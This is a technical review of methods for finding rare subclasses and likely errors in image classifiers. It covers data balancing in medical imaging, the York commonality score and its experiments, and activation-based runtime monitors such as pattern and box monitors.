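Balancing the training data by sex worked in the skin-lesion experiment, but balancing it by age didn't. Raumanns and colleagues divided patients into five age groups and trained networks on mostly younger patients, mostly older patients or equal numbers from each group. All three versions did best on patients aged 50 or under, even when those patients made up only 5% of the training data. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes hide signs of disease in older skin, which would explain why equal numbers didn't close the gap.

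Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, balanced their training data across three skin-tone groups and still found AUCs of 0.83, 0.86 and 0.93. The lightest group had the lowest AUC, the reverse of the pooled result. Their training set had only 165 images, about 55 per group, and the selected images may have been harder in some groups than in others. When they trained on 165 images from the lightest group alone, its AUC rose to 0.87.

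Evidence that balancing demographic groups reduces bias in face recognition is also mixed. *SynthFaces* (2026) compared models trained on two sets of artificial faces. The ratio of error rates between racial groups, where 1 means equality, averaged 1.10 for a demographically balanced set and 1.53 for the other, though the sets may differ in more than their balance. *Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which balancing men and women did not necessarily reduce bias, and lists hairstyle and make-up among the other possible causes.

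In chest imaging, the effect of balancing the data depends on which attribute is balanced. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better results for men than for women in three collections. The gap was smaller in the two collections with more equal numbers of men and women. Alloula and colleagues tested two large models pretrained on X-rays. Balancing the data for further training by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the direction of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points. They had predicted this from how far apart the subgroups' features were.

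*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model wrongly gave women the all-clear more often than men, even though women accounted for 48% of the images in its training collection, MIMIC. The same was true of Black patients and adults under 40, who received more false all-clears than other groups. Groups with more false all-clears tended to have fewer false alarms, which suggests that the decision threshold was part of the problem.

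Two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates at a shared threshold. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, that group gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. But 107 models had significantly different false-positive rates at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6. The same pattern appeared with feature networks pretrained on racially balanced data.

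Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold for each patient group before retraining a model. This can help when the model ranks each group's images equally well and someone has recorded each patient's group. Neither condition held for the collapsed lungs without drains. Their AUC was much lower, and nobody had labelled them until a radiologist looked through the errors.

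## How is the commonality score computed?

The radiologist who found the undrained lungs had to look through a network's errors, which takes labelled pictures and an expert's time. Paterson and Calinescu designed the commonality score to shorten that search. It depends only on which neurons a picture activates and on a table of counts from the training data. The picture itself needs no label, so developers can also use the score after deployment.

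### Counting and scoring

Developers build the table once, after training. They run every training example through the network and record which penultimate-layer neurons it activates. For each neuron *i* and class *j*, they compute *cᵢⱼ*, the number of training examples of class *j* that activate neuron *i*. The York digit classifier has 128 penultimate-layer neurons and ten classes, so its table holds 1,280 counts. The cat-and-dog classifier has 512 such neurons and two classes, so its table holds 1,024.

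The network then classifies a new picture. If it predicts class *j*, the picture's score is

score = (sum of *cᵢⱼ* over the neurons the picture activates) / (sum of *cᵢⱼ* over all neurons).

Suppose a network has four neurons in its penultimate layer and a class has 100 training examples. The 90 common examples activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the 10 rare ones activate neurons 3 and 4.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum | Score |
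|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training count | 90 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 290 | |
| Common pattern | 90 | 90 | 100 | – | 280 | 280/290 = 0.97 |
| Rare pattern | – | – | 100 | 10 | 110 | 110/290 = 0.38 |

The rare pattern scores low mainly because neurons 1 and 2 are inactive, so it loses 180 of the 290 points. Neuron 4, which only the rare examples activate, adds just 10.

The size of the class cancels out of the score. If developers duplicate every cat picture, all the cat counts double and every score stays the same. Class imbalance therefore has no direct effect on the score, although it may affect which features the network learns.

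Scores from different classes are harder to compare. In the example, the average score of the 100 training examples is 0.91. If each of the four neurons were active for a random half of the class, the average would be 0.5, so a score of 0.5 would be ordinary. The York scores were generally lower for cats and dogs than for digits. It is therefore safer to compare a picture's score with those of other pictures in the same predicted class than to use one cutoff for all classes.

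To use the formula, one must also decide when a neuron counts as active. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, describe zero as a natural cutoff for neurons that replace negative sums with zero. Other networks use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the choice of cutoff matters more. Even with a cutoff of zero, the penultimate neurons in the York cat-and-dog classifier could be read before or after a batch normalisation step, which shifts and rescales their outputs. A weakly active neuron can be above zero before this step and below zero after it, so anyone repeating the method has to read the neurons at the same point for the counts and for the scores.

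Scoring a picture takes little computation. The network has already computed the activations to classify the picture, and developers can store the denominator for each class, so the digit classifier needs at most 128 additions and one division per picture. The computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons and doesn't depend on the number of training examples, although building the table takes one pass through all of them.

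### The training loop

During development, developers use the score to choose a short list of pictures for people to examine. They train a network that performs acceptably, build the table of counts and score every picture in the test set. They then ask one or more people to compare the lowest-scoring pictures with the highest-scoring ones. The number of pictures depends on how many those people can examine; Paterson and Calinescu used 25 of each. Paterson and Calinescu also compared pictures within one class at a time, so that differences in scores between classes did not affect the comparison.

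The reviewers look for a feature that most of the low-scoring pictures share and most of the high-scoring ones lack, such as light fur. If they find one, the developers add training examples with that feature, retrain the network and start again. They must also rebuild the table, because retraining changes what each neuron responds to. The loop ends when the reviewers find no feature that the developers could act on.

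New examples can come from collecting more pictures or from scaling, rotating or shifting the colours of existing ones. Which method works depends on the feature. For example, a colour shift might turn a dark cat into a passable light one, but rotating a 4 with an open top won't close it.

The score alone can't show that a feature is rare. There will always be 25 lowest-scoring pictures, even when nothing is rare, and people comparing two small sets may notice a difference that arose by chance. Paterson and Calinescu therefore drew random training pictures to check that the named features were uncommon.

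A rise in the score after retraining is weak evidence that the problem has gone. Suppose the developers in the four-neuron example collect 80 more rare examples, giving the class 90 of each kind, and the neurons respond as before. The counts become 90, 90, 180 and 90. The rare pattern now scores 270/450, or 0.60, and the common one falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The gap has narrowed only because the counts changed. It would have narrowed even if the network still misclassified every rare picture, so developers need to measure the subclass's error rate separately.

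They should also measure it on fresh pictures. The loop uses the test set to decide what data to add, so accuracy on that set is no longer an independent check. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), also from York, calls for a third dataset besides the development data and the developers' own test data. The developers don't see this verification data, and it is used only once they consider the model fit for release. The guidance explains that developers can always find a model that handles a particular picture they know about, but that model may still fail on others of the same kind.

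### Referring low scores at run time

When developers no longer plan to retrain the network, they can use the score to decide which predictions to check. The system computes a score for each prediction. If the score is below a threshold, the system sends the picture to a second classifier or a person to confirm or correct the predicted class. Otherwise, it accepts the prediction.

Paterson and Calinescu set the threshold with Tukey's fence, a standard rule for finding outliers:

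threshold = *Q*₁ − 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

A quarter of the training scores fall below the lower quartile, *Q*₁, and a quarter exceed the upper quartile, *Q*₃. With quartiles of 0.80 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.80 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.65. A picture with a score of 0.38 falls below this threshold, so it goes to the second check.

The York paper calls the upper quartile *Q*₁ and the lower *Q*₃, the reverse of the usual names given in *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. Read literally, the paper's wording would set the threshold at 0.90 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 1.05, and the system would refer every picture because no score can exceed 1. The mistake appears to be only in the text, because Paterson and Calinescu report a threshold of about 0.52 for cats and dogs, at which the system referred less than 4% of new pictures.

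The factor of 1.5 is a convention that developers can change. With the same quartiles, a factor of 1 gives a threshold of 0.70 and more referrals, while a factor of 3 gives 0.50 and fewer. The share of pictures referred also depends on how the scores are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution, about 0.35% would fall below the threshold at a factor of 1.5, but a long tail of low scores can raise that share considerably.

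The fence can also be too low to catch anything. In NIST's worked example, the lower fence is −39, which is below all 90 measurements (they range from 30 to 1,441). For the commonality score, the fence is below zero whenever the lower quartile is less than 60% of the upper one. If 30 of the 100 training examples in the four-neuron class had the second pattern, the two patterns would score 0.89 and 0.48. These would also be the quartiles, so the fence would be at −0.13 and the system would refer nothing. A subclass with a 30% share is hardly rare, but several rare subclasses that together make up more than a quarter of the data can have the same effect. This is plausible, given how much of the data may belong to Feldman's long tail.

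In *Class Introspection*, Kage and Andreadis (2021) raise the related objection that large numbers of atypical training examples distort the counts and make individual anomalies harder to detect. They were proposing a competing method, but the arithmetic supports their objection. As the second pattern's share rises from 10% to 30%, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.59 to 0.41.

The threshold can be set for the whole network, as Paterson and Calinescu did for cats and dogs, or separately for each class. With a single threshold, a class whose neurons respond less consistently will have more of its pictures referred, whether or not the network makes more errors on them. The paper's method and the University of York website both specify taking the quartiles from the training data's scores. Memorisation may push those scores above the scores of new pictures, so a threshold from held-out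 pictures would give a better estimate of how many referrals to expect.

### Silent neurons, combinations and strength

Activating another neuron can only add to the numerator, so it never lowers the score. In the four-neuron example, a picture that activates all four neurons gets the maximum score, 290/290 = 1.0, even though no training example activated all four.

The same flaw can hide a rare subclass that is well represented in the training table. Suppose white cats activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, like all other cats, and also neuron 4, which responds to white fur. With 90 dark cats and 10 white ones, the counts are 100, 100, 100 and 10. The dark cats score 0.97, while the white cats get the highest possible score, 1.0, because they activate every neuron that the dark cats do, plus neuron 4. A subclass gets a low score only if it fails to activate some neurons that most of its class activates.

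Networks may well have neurons like the fourth one. *RAIGen* (2026), which looks for rare attributes in image generators, found that the least active learned internal units tended to correspond to rare features in a toy setting where the true features were known. This supports the general idea that activation counts carry information about rarity, but the commonality score gives the least active units the least weight.

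Other subclasses may have no neuron that responds specifically to them. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) examined a network trained on broad classes made up of 100 unlabelled subclasses from CIFAR-100, and identified the neuron that best distinguished each subclass from the rest of its class. The best neuron for rockets behaved as if it had been trained to detect them, but only a few subclasses had such a selective neuron. If a rare subclass produces the same on-off pattern as the rest of its class, it will get the same score.

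Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that familiar pictures activate fewer penultimate neurons than out-of-distribution ones do. Their score is the sum of all activation strengths divided by the number of active neurons. On a network trained on ImageNet, its AUC for separating familiar from out-of-distribution pictures was 0.92. Without the division it was 0.58, slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the division made much less difference (0.95 with it, 0.92 without).

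If unfamiliar pictures activate more neurons, the commonality score moves in the wrong direction, though only slightly if the class seldom activates the extra neurons. Park and colleagues tested out-of-distribution pictures, not rare subclasses, and their result may not hold for every network. Scores of this kind assume that unfamiliar pictures produce weaker features overall, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that some models violate this assumption.

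Dividing the commonality score by the number of active neurons would only partly fix it. The score would then be the average share of the class that activates each active neuron. In the original example, the common pattern would score 0.93, the rare one 0.55 and the unseen four-neuron pattern 0.73, which is a more sensible order. But a picture that activated only neuron 3 would score 1.0, higher than the common pattern, even though no training example did that either.

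The counts also don't record which neurons are active together. Suppose half the examples in a class activate neurons 1 and 2 and the other half activate neurons 3 and 4. All four counts are then equal, so any pair of these neurons scores 0.5, including neurons 1 and 3, which were never active together in training. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two neurons whose values are each within the normal range but whose combination is not. Paterson and Calinescu acknowledged this limitation and wanted a measure of commonality to include interactions between neurons. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) keeps the combinations by storing whole patterns of active and inactive neurons, which requires a much larger record.

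Finally, a neuron that is barely active counts as much as one that responds strongly. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) found that out-of-distribution pictures activate the core features of the class the network assigns them to, but more weakly than real members of the class. On-off counts discard that difference. Using strength instead isn't straightforward, because unfamiliar pictures can also cause stronger activations. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an ImageNet network in which they produced unusually high activations in some penultimate-layer neurons, which led to overconfident predictions. Counting on-off states at least prevents a few extreme values from dominating the score.

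### When the predicted class is wrong

At run time the score has to use the predicted class, which may be wrong. Suppose the class in the original example is A, and there is also a class B whose 100 training examples all activate neurons 3 and 4, so its counts are 0, 0, 100 and 100. Then a picture from the rare part of A also activates neurons 3 and 4.

A picture in this subclass scores 0.38 if the network correctly predicts A, so the referral rule sends it to a person for checking. If the network wrongly predicts B, the picture scores 200/200, or 1.0, and the system accepts the error.

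Real layers have hundreds of neurons, so a rare subclass will seldom overlap completely with another class. On the York datasets, predictions with low scores were wrong more often than average, so the score was still informative there despite this problem. But the example describes a common mistake, in which a network assigns a picture to class B because the picture activates the features of class B. *Sparsity as a Key* offers this explanation for out-of-distribution pictures, which activated the features of their predicted class and hardly any features of other classes. Such an error will tend to have a higher score than one in which the picture resembles no class.

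During development, the test pictures have labels, so developers can avoid this problem by scoring each picture against its true class. The misclassified picture would then score 0.38. Paterson and Calinescu instead showed their volunteers only correctly classified cats. This prevents misclassified pictures from distorting the comparison, but it leaves out the members of the subclass on which the network fails.

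### Low scores that have nothing to do with rarity

A picture's score depends on how many neurons it activates, as well as on how common it is. In the example with 90 training examples of each kind, the first kind scored 0.80 and the second scored 0.60 because it activated two neurons instead of three. With these patterns, the second kind would have to make up two thirds of the class for the scores to be equal. A blurred or badly lit picture may also score low because it activates few neurons.

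Mislabelled and poor-quality pictures also get low scores. Besides light fur, the York volunteers mentioned stretched photographs, poor image quality, odd poses and pictures showing only part of a cat. Some of these might be rare subclasses worth adding to the training data, while others are defects. Kage and Andreadis object that the score finds individual examples that are mislabelled or far from the average, and doesn't identify subclasses. They are right about the formula, which gives each picture a number and doesn't group pictures together. In the York method, people do the grouping by comparing the pictures, so the method finds a subclass only if they can see what the low-scoring pictures have in common.

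## What did the commonality experiments find?

Paterson and Calinescu used the digit classifier and the cat-and-dog classifier to test whether networks misclassify low-scoring pictures more often, whether people can see what those pictures share, and whether acting on the score reduces errors. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2021) is a revision of the 2019 paper for AITest, a conference on testing AI.

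### Low scores and errors

The researchers scored every picture in each test set and used a box plot to pick out the unusually low scores. The cat-and-dog test pictures came from a Kaggle competition that published them without labels, so they chose 5,000 at random, labelled them by hand and discarded 11 that showed neither animal.

| | Digits | Cats and dogs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test pictures | 10,000 | 4,989 |
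| Errors | 87 (0.87%) | 526 (10.5%) |
| Low-scoring outliers | 356 | 190 |
| Errors among the outliers | 40 (11.2%) | 39 (20.5%) or 33 (17.4%) |
| Outliers' share of all errors | 46% | 7% or 6% |

On the digits, the score separated risky pictures from safe ones well. The network was almost 13 times as likely to misclassify an outlier as an average test picture, and its error rate on the remaining 9,644 pictures was only 0.49%. When the researchers sorted the test set by score into ten groups of 1,000, the number of errors fell as the score rose. Even so, the network classified 316 of the 356 outliers correctly.

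The result for cats and dogs was weaker, and the paper gives two versions of it. One passage reports 39 errors among the 190 outliers. Another reports 19 errors among the 144 outlier cats and 14 among the 46 outlier dogs, or 33 in total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both totals are well above the average of 20 errors expected in 190 randomly chosen pictures.

Comparing the two networks by the outliers' share of all errors isn't quite fair, because the 356 digit outliers could have included all 87 errors, whereas the 190 outliers among the cat and dog pictures could have included at most 36% of the 526 errors. Those 190 included only 6% or 7%, so most of the cat and dog network's errors were on pictures with ordinary scores.

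A low score was also a stronger sign of error for dogs than for cats. The network misclassified 30% of the low-scoring dogs and 13% of the low-scoring cats. If the test set had about as many cats as dogs, the network misclassified about 12% of all dogs and about 9% of all cats.

### What the volunteers saw

These error rates don't show whether rare subclasses were responsible, so the researchers asked people to look at the pictures. They chose two digits at random, 4 and 7, and took the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring test pictures of each. They did the same for cats that the network had classified correctly.

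About 20 volunteers from the university's computer science department, including support staff, students and academics, worked in nine groups. The researchers told them that the low-scoring pictures were rare and that their answers should help collect more of them. Each group then listed features present in the low-scoring set but missing from the high-scoring one.

| Feature | Groups that named it | Share of the class in the training data |
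|---|---:|---:|
| Fours closed into a triangle | 8 of 9 | 6% |
| Sevens with a horizontal bar | 6 of 9 | 13% |
| Light-coloured cats | 6 of 9 | under 10% |

This much agreement is notable because the question was open-ended and the groups also mentioned thick strokes, slants, broken lines and strange poses. But all nine groups looked at the same 50 pictures, so their agreement shows only that the difference was easy to see in those pictures. A second set of low-scoring fours might have looked different. The volunteers also knew which set was supposed to be rare. No group compared two randomly chosen sets, so there is no baseline for how often people would agree on a difference that arose by chance.

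The researchers checked the training data and found that all three features were uncommon there, which makes chance a less likely explanation. At least one feature was also overrepresented among the low-scoring images. Eight of the 25 low-scoring fours were triangular, while a 6% share would predict one or two. The other 17 had some other peculiarity, or none that the groups agreed on.

To test whether developers could have found the light-coloured cats more simply by looking at the network's mistakes, the researchers compared 25 randomly chosen misclassified cats with 25 correctly classified ones. Light-coloured cats did not dominate the misclassified set, and they struggled to find any feature that distinguished the two sets. The researchers concluded that the commonality score was necessary for finding rare subclasses in this dataset.

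The comparison also allows a less favourable conclusion, that the network may not have made many more errors on light-coloured cats than on others. Suppose light-coloured cats make up 10% of cats and the network misclassifies them twice as often as the rest. They would then account for 18% of the misclassified cats, or four or five pictures in a sample of 25, compared with two or three if their error rate were the same as other cats'. Few people would notice such a small difference. The researchers also did this inspection themselves, already knowing which feature the volunteers had named.

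The experiment provides good evidence that the score can lead people to uncommon kinds of picture, but much less evidence that the network did badly on them. The paper doesn't give the error rates that would have shown this for light-coloured cats, triangular fours or barred sevens.

### Adding the missing pictures

For the digits, the researchers added 1,000 triangular fours to the training data, retrained the network and scored the test set again. The number of triangular fours among the 25 lowest-scoring fours fell from eight to four, and one appeared among the 25 highest-scoring fours. Adding 1,000 barred sevens had no comparable effect, but after adding 4,000, the researchers found fewer barred sevens in the lowest-scoring set and two in the highest-scoring set. About 48% of the training sevens then had a bar.

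The researchers suggest that sevens needed more examples because a 7 is a simpler shape than a 4. Another possible reason is that barred sevens activate fewer of the neurons common in their class, which would keep their scores low even once they were no longer rare.

The paper reports no error rates for either digit after these additions, and higher scores alone don't show that the network became more accurate.

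In the cat experiment, the researchers ran an automated image search for "white cat", retrieved 1,000 pictures and removed the unsuitable ones. They added the remaining 705 to the training data and trained a new network with the same structure and settings. Errors on the test set fell from 526 to 484, a reduction of 8%, and accuracy rose from 89.46% to 90.30%.

The scores changed much more. The gap between the highest and lowest score shrank from 0.71 to 0.51, and the number of outliers fell from 190 to 10. The 25 lowest-scoring cats were no longer mostly light in colour. Many were patterned cats on brown backgrounds. The researchers could have investigated these in another round of the training loop.

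If the added pictures had helped as intended, most of the improvement should have been on cats. The paper's counts let us check this. In the table, "low-scoring" pictures are those that were outliers for the original network.

| Test pictures | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-scoring cats | 19 | 12 |
| Other cats | 205 | 210 |
| All cats | 224 | 222 |
| All dogs | 302 | 262 |

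Errors on cats barely changed, and dogs accounted for 40 of the 42 errors that disappeared. The new network still misclassified all 14 low-scoring dogs that the original got wrong, so the improvement did not come from low-scoring dogs.

Paterson and Calinescu say this is unsurprising, because improving the specificity of one class in a two-class problem necessarily improves the accuracy of both. But specificity for cats is the share of dogs that the network doesn't mistake for cats, so higher specificity is the same thing as fewer errors on dogs. It doesn't explain why adding cats would reduce those errors. If anything, adding 705 cats should make a network more likely to predict "cat" and so cause more errors on dogs.

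The result for low-scoring cats is the best evidence for the remedy. The new network corrected nine of the 19 errors and made two new ones. This improvement is what we would expect if the method works, but the numbers are small. If each of the 11 changes had been equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6.5% of the time. The 144 low-scoring cats also included some that were unusual for reasons other than colour.

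Chance may also account for part of the overall improvement. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values will usually make somewhat different errors, and the paper compares only one network before the addition with one after it. It also doesn't compare against a network given 705 extra cats of any colour. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) included such a control in a similar experiment, repeated over five runs, and found that targeted pictures raised accuracy on scarce subclasses more than randomly selected ones did.

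Fur colour may not have been the relevant feature. Some volunteers mentioned light backgrounds as well as light fur, and pictures found by searching for white cats may differ from the original photographs in both.

The paper concludes that the additional pictures reduced the misclassification rate for light-coloured cats. That may be true, but the researchers didn't measure it, although doing so would have taken little work. Light-coloured cats make up under 10% of the cats, so a test set with about 2,500 cats would have fewer than 250 light-coloured ones to label. Comparing the two networks on those pictures would have tested the claim directly.

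### Flagging pictures at run time

For the run-time test, the researchers applied the original cat-and-dog network to 6,934 unlabelled pictures that they had not used before. They flagged every picture with a score below 0.5151. The revised paper says this threshold came from test-set scores, while the University of York website says it came from training scores. Neither set included the new pictures, so the threshold was not chosen using the pictures it was tested on.

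The system flagged 247 pictures, and the researchers checked each one by eye. The network had misclassified 42 of them, or 17%. At the test set's error rate, 247 random pictures would contain about 26 errors, and would contain 42 or more only about once in a thousand tries, so the score was informative. By the website's calculation, someone checking pictures at random would have had to look at 398 to find 42 errors, about 150 more than the researchers checked.

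However, the system missed most of the errors. At the same error rate, the 6,934 pictures would contain about 731 errors, and the system flagged about 6% of them. If a person had corrected all 42 flagged errors, the overall error rate would have fallen from 10.5% to about 9.9%. About 10.3% of the 6,687 accepted predictions would still have been wrong. These are estimates, because nobody labelled the accepted pictures. Like the flagged pictures, the digit outliers made up 3.6% of their test set, but they contained 46% of its errors.

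The University of York's published list of flagged pictures suggests one reason for the modest result. The network had predicted "cat" for nearly four fifths of them, but only about 13% of those predictions were wrong, compared with about 28% of the flagged "dog" predictions. If the test set was evenly split between cats and dogs, about 12% of all "cat" predictions and 9% of all "dog" predictions were wrong. A low score was therefore almost no help in identifying wrong "cat" predictions, yet "cat" predictions took up most of the checking.

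A separate threshold for each class might have found more errors for the same amount of work, but the difference between the classes is uncertain because there were only 53 flagged "dog" predictions.

More seriously, the researchers didn't compare the commonality score with softmax confidence, which the network already outputs. In a two-class problem, the least confident predictions have a confidence just above 0.5. If that confidence is accurate, nearly half of those predictions are wrong, compared with 17% of the pictures that the commonality score flagged. Softmax confidence may be much less accurate in practice, but testing it would take almost no extra work.

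The revised paper cites Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 work on softmax confidence. It groups that work with methods that need labelled outliers, although Hendrycks and Gimpel's basic method doesn't need any. Paterson and Calinescu left a systematic comparison with other techniques to future work.

### Later work

No such comparison appears to have been published by late 2026, and there is no sign that anyone has replicated the experiments or used the score in practice. A few later papers mention the score without testing it. Kage and Andreadis, for example, compared their method only with clustering of the raw images. They created their subclasses by merging two MNIST digits into one class, so neither subclass was rare.

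Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, relate the commonality score to SafeML, a monitoring method that compares batches of new inputs with the training data. They note that the score requires access to the network's internal neurons, while SafeML works with any kind of model. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cite the York work in one sentence about related ideas.

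The closest independent evidence comes from *Node co-activations as a means of error detection* (Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen, 2022). The paper treated a pair of neurons, *n* and *m*, as rare if less than a cutoff share, such as 5%, of the training pictures that activated *n* also activated *m*. It then counted how many rare pairs each test picture activated. Unlike the commonality score, this count takes combinations of neurons into account.

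The commonality experiments used four networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each network's training data left out one class. The table gives the number of rare pairs per picture for a network trained without ankle boots.

| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Ankle boots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test pictures | 8,265 | 735 | 1,000 |
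| Mean | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |

Pictures from the missing class activated about three times as many rare pairs on average. Misclassified pictures from familiar classes activated only slightly more than correctly classified ones, and the highest count, 739,477, came from a correctly classified picture. The difference between correctly classified and misclassified pictures was statistically significant for this network but not for one trained without shirts, which made only 391 errors on familiar classes. In a much smaller network, rare pairs hardly ever occurred. At the 5% cutoff, 1.6% of correctly classified pictures activated one, compared with 2.6% of misclassified pictures and 4.2% of pictures from the missing class.

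Myllyaho and colleagues concluded that their measure was promising for detecting changes in the incoming data, but much less so for catching individual errors. They suggest this may be partly because their counts included training pictures that the network misclassified, so a combination of neurons that leads to errors could look normal. The York table also includes misclassified training pictures.

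Their result can't be applied directly to the commonality score, because they pooled all the classes when deciding which pairs were rare. A pair that is common in pictures of coats therefore counts as normal even if the network predicts "dress". The commonality score compares each picture only with its predicted class. This might make some errors easier to detect, but nobody has tested the two measures on the same network.

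## How else can a network's activations reveal unfamiliar inputs?

The commonality score ignores which neurons are active together, so in the four-neuron example it is highest for a pattern that no training picture produced. Other methods use more of the information in the same activations, such as whole patterns, ranges of values, distances to training pictures or pairs of neurons.

### Storing whole patterns

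Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Hirotoshi Yasuoka proposed a pattern monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, a year before the York paper. After training, they run the training pictures through the network again. For each class, they store every on-off pattern that a correctly classified picture produces in a layer near the output. At run time, the monitor compares a new picture's pattern with each one stored for the predicted class. It counts the neurons in which the two patterns differ, which is their Hamming distance, and raises a warning if the distance to every stored pattern is greater than a chosen limit γ.

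The example class has two stored patterns, 1110 from the 90 common pictures and 0011 from the 10 rare ones. The unseen pattern 1111 differs from the first in one neuron and from the second in two. With γ = 0, the monitor therefore flags the picture that the commonality score passes. With γ = 1 it accepts that picture, and with γ = 2 it accepts all 16 possible patterns. A tolerance of one or two neurons has much less effect in a layer of 128 neurons.

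However, the monitor never warns about the rare pattern 0011, which has a commonality score of only 0.38. It doesn't record how many training pictures produced a pattern, so a single correctly classified picture makes a pattern familiar. In a large layer, a new member of a rare subclass may still trigger a warning, because a few training pictures can't cover all the patterns the subclass might produce. Like the commonality score, the monitor misses an error if the picture's pattern is familiar in the wrongly predicted class.

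The researchers tested the monitor on a 40-neuron layer of an MNIST network with an error rate of 1.19%. The table scales their results to 10,000 pictures, of which the network would misclassify 119.

| γ | Flagged | Errors among them | False alarms | Share of all errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

In the York digit result, 356 low-scoring pictures contained 46% of the errors. A straight line between the first two rows also gives 46% at 356 pictures, so the two methods look about equally good on digits, although the figures come from different networks.

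On German traffic signs, the researchers monitored only the stop-sign class. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 33% of the pictures, and the network had misclassified 10% of those. With γ = 3, the monitor flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 55% of those. Developers are meant to choose γ using a validation set, and these figures come from validation pictures too, so results on new pictures could be slightly worse.

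The monitor stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, which compactly represents a set of on-off strings. Looking up a pattern takes time proportional to the number of neurons, however many patterns the diagram holds. In practice, a diagram can handle only about 200 neurons, fewer than the 512 in the York cat-and-dog classifier. For larger layers, the researchers monitor only the neurons that most influence the class's output. This could exclude a neuron that responds to white fur if it has little effect on the score for "cat". The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later version that avoids the limit by storing the patterns as arrays and comparing them in parallel on a graphics processor, although the amount of work then grows with the number of stored patterns.

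### Reducing false alarms

Real cameras can make an on-off monitor unstable, because a small change in light may switch a weakly active neuron on or off. Cheng (2020) ran into this problem on a laboratory race track, as described in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*.

The remedy requires choosing an earlier layer, or the pixels themselves, and a maximum change Δ. For each training picture, an algorithm computes lower and upper limits on the value each monitored neuron could take if every value in the earlier layer changed by up to Δ. If both limits are above the cutoff, the monitor stores "on", and if both are at or below it, the monitor stores "off". Otherwise it accepts either state. This guarantees that the monitor won't warn about a picture whose values in the earlier layer are all within Δ of those of some training picture.

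In the laboratory, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and some monitors in the same tests raised none but rarely warned about anything. The extra tolerance can also make the monitor miss new combinations. If neuron 4 was almost active in the common pictures of the example class, the monitor would store 111 followed by "either" and accept 1111 even with γ = 0.

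### Recording ranges of values

On-off patterns don't show whether a neuron is far more active than it ever was in training. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values during training in *Outside the Box*. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor warns when a new picture's values fall outside it.

A single box also doesn't record which neurons are active together. If active neurons in the example have the value 1 and inactive ones 0, then neurons 1, 2 and 4 range from 0 to 1 and neuron 3 is always 1, so the box contains 1111. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters of similar pictures and build a box for each cluster. With separate boxes for the common and rare pictures, 1111 lies outside both.

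If the clustering puts a rare subclass's few training pictures in their own box, the box will be small, and new members of the subclass may often fall outside it. If it groups them with common pictures, the shared box stretches to cover combinations of activations that never occurred in training. A mislabelled picture can stretch a box in the same way.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, build boxes from misclassified examples as well as correctly classified ones. Their monitor accepts a picture that lies only in boxes from correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. Other monitors discard the information in misclassified examples, but a well-fitted network produces few of them. The traffic-sign network above misclassified only one training picture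 in 5,000. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) similarly compares a new picture's heatmap of semantic features with stored summaries to detect likely misclassifications.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns and boxes. The method clusters each class's training pictures by their on-off patterns, at least in networks without convolutional layers, then builds boxes from the activation values of several layers. For each box of the predicted class, it counts the values that fall outside, and the smallest count is the score. In the example, 1111 violates one range of the common box and two of the rare box, so it scores 1. Because the score is graded rather than yes-or-no, developers can choose the threshold.

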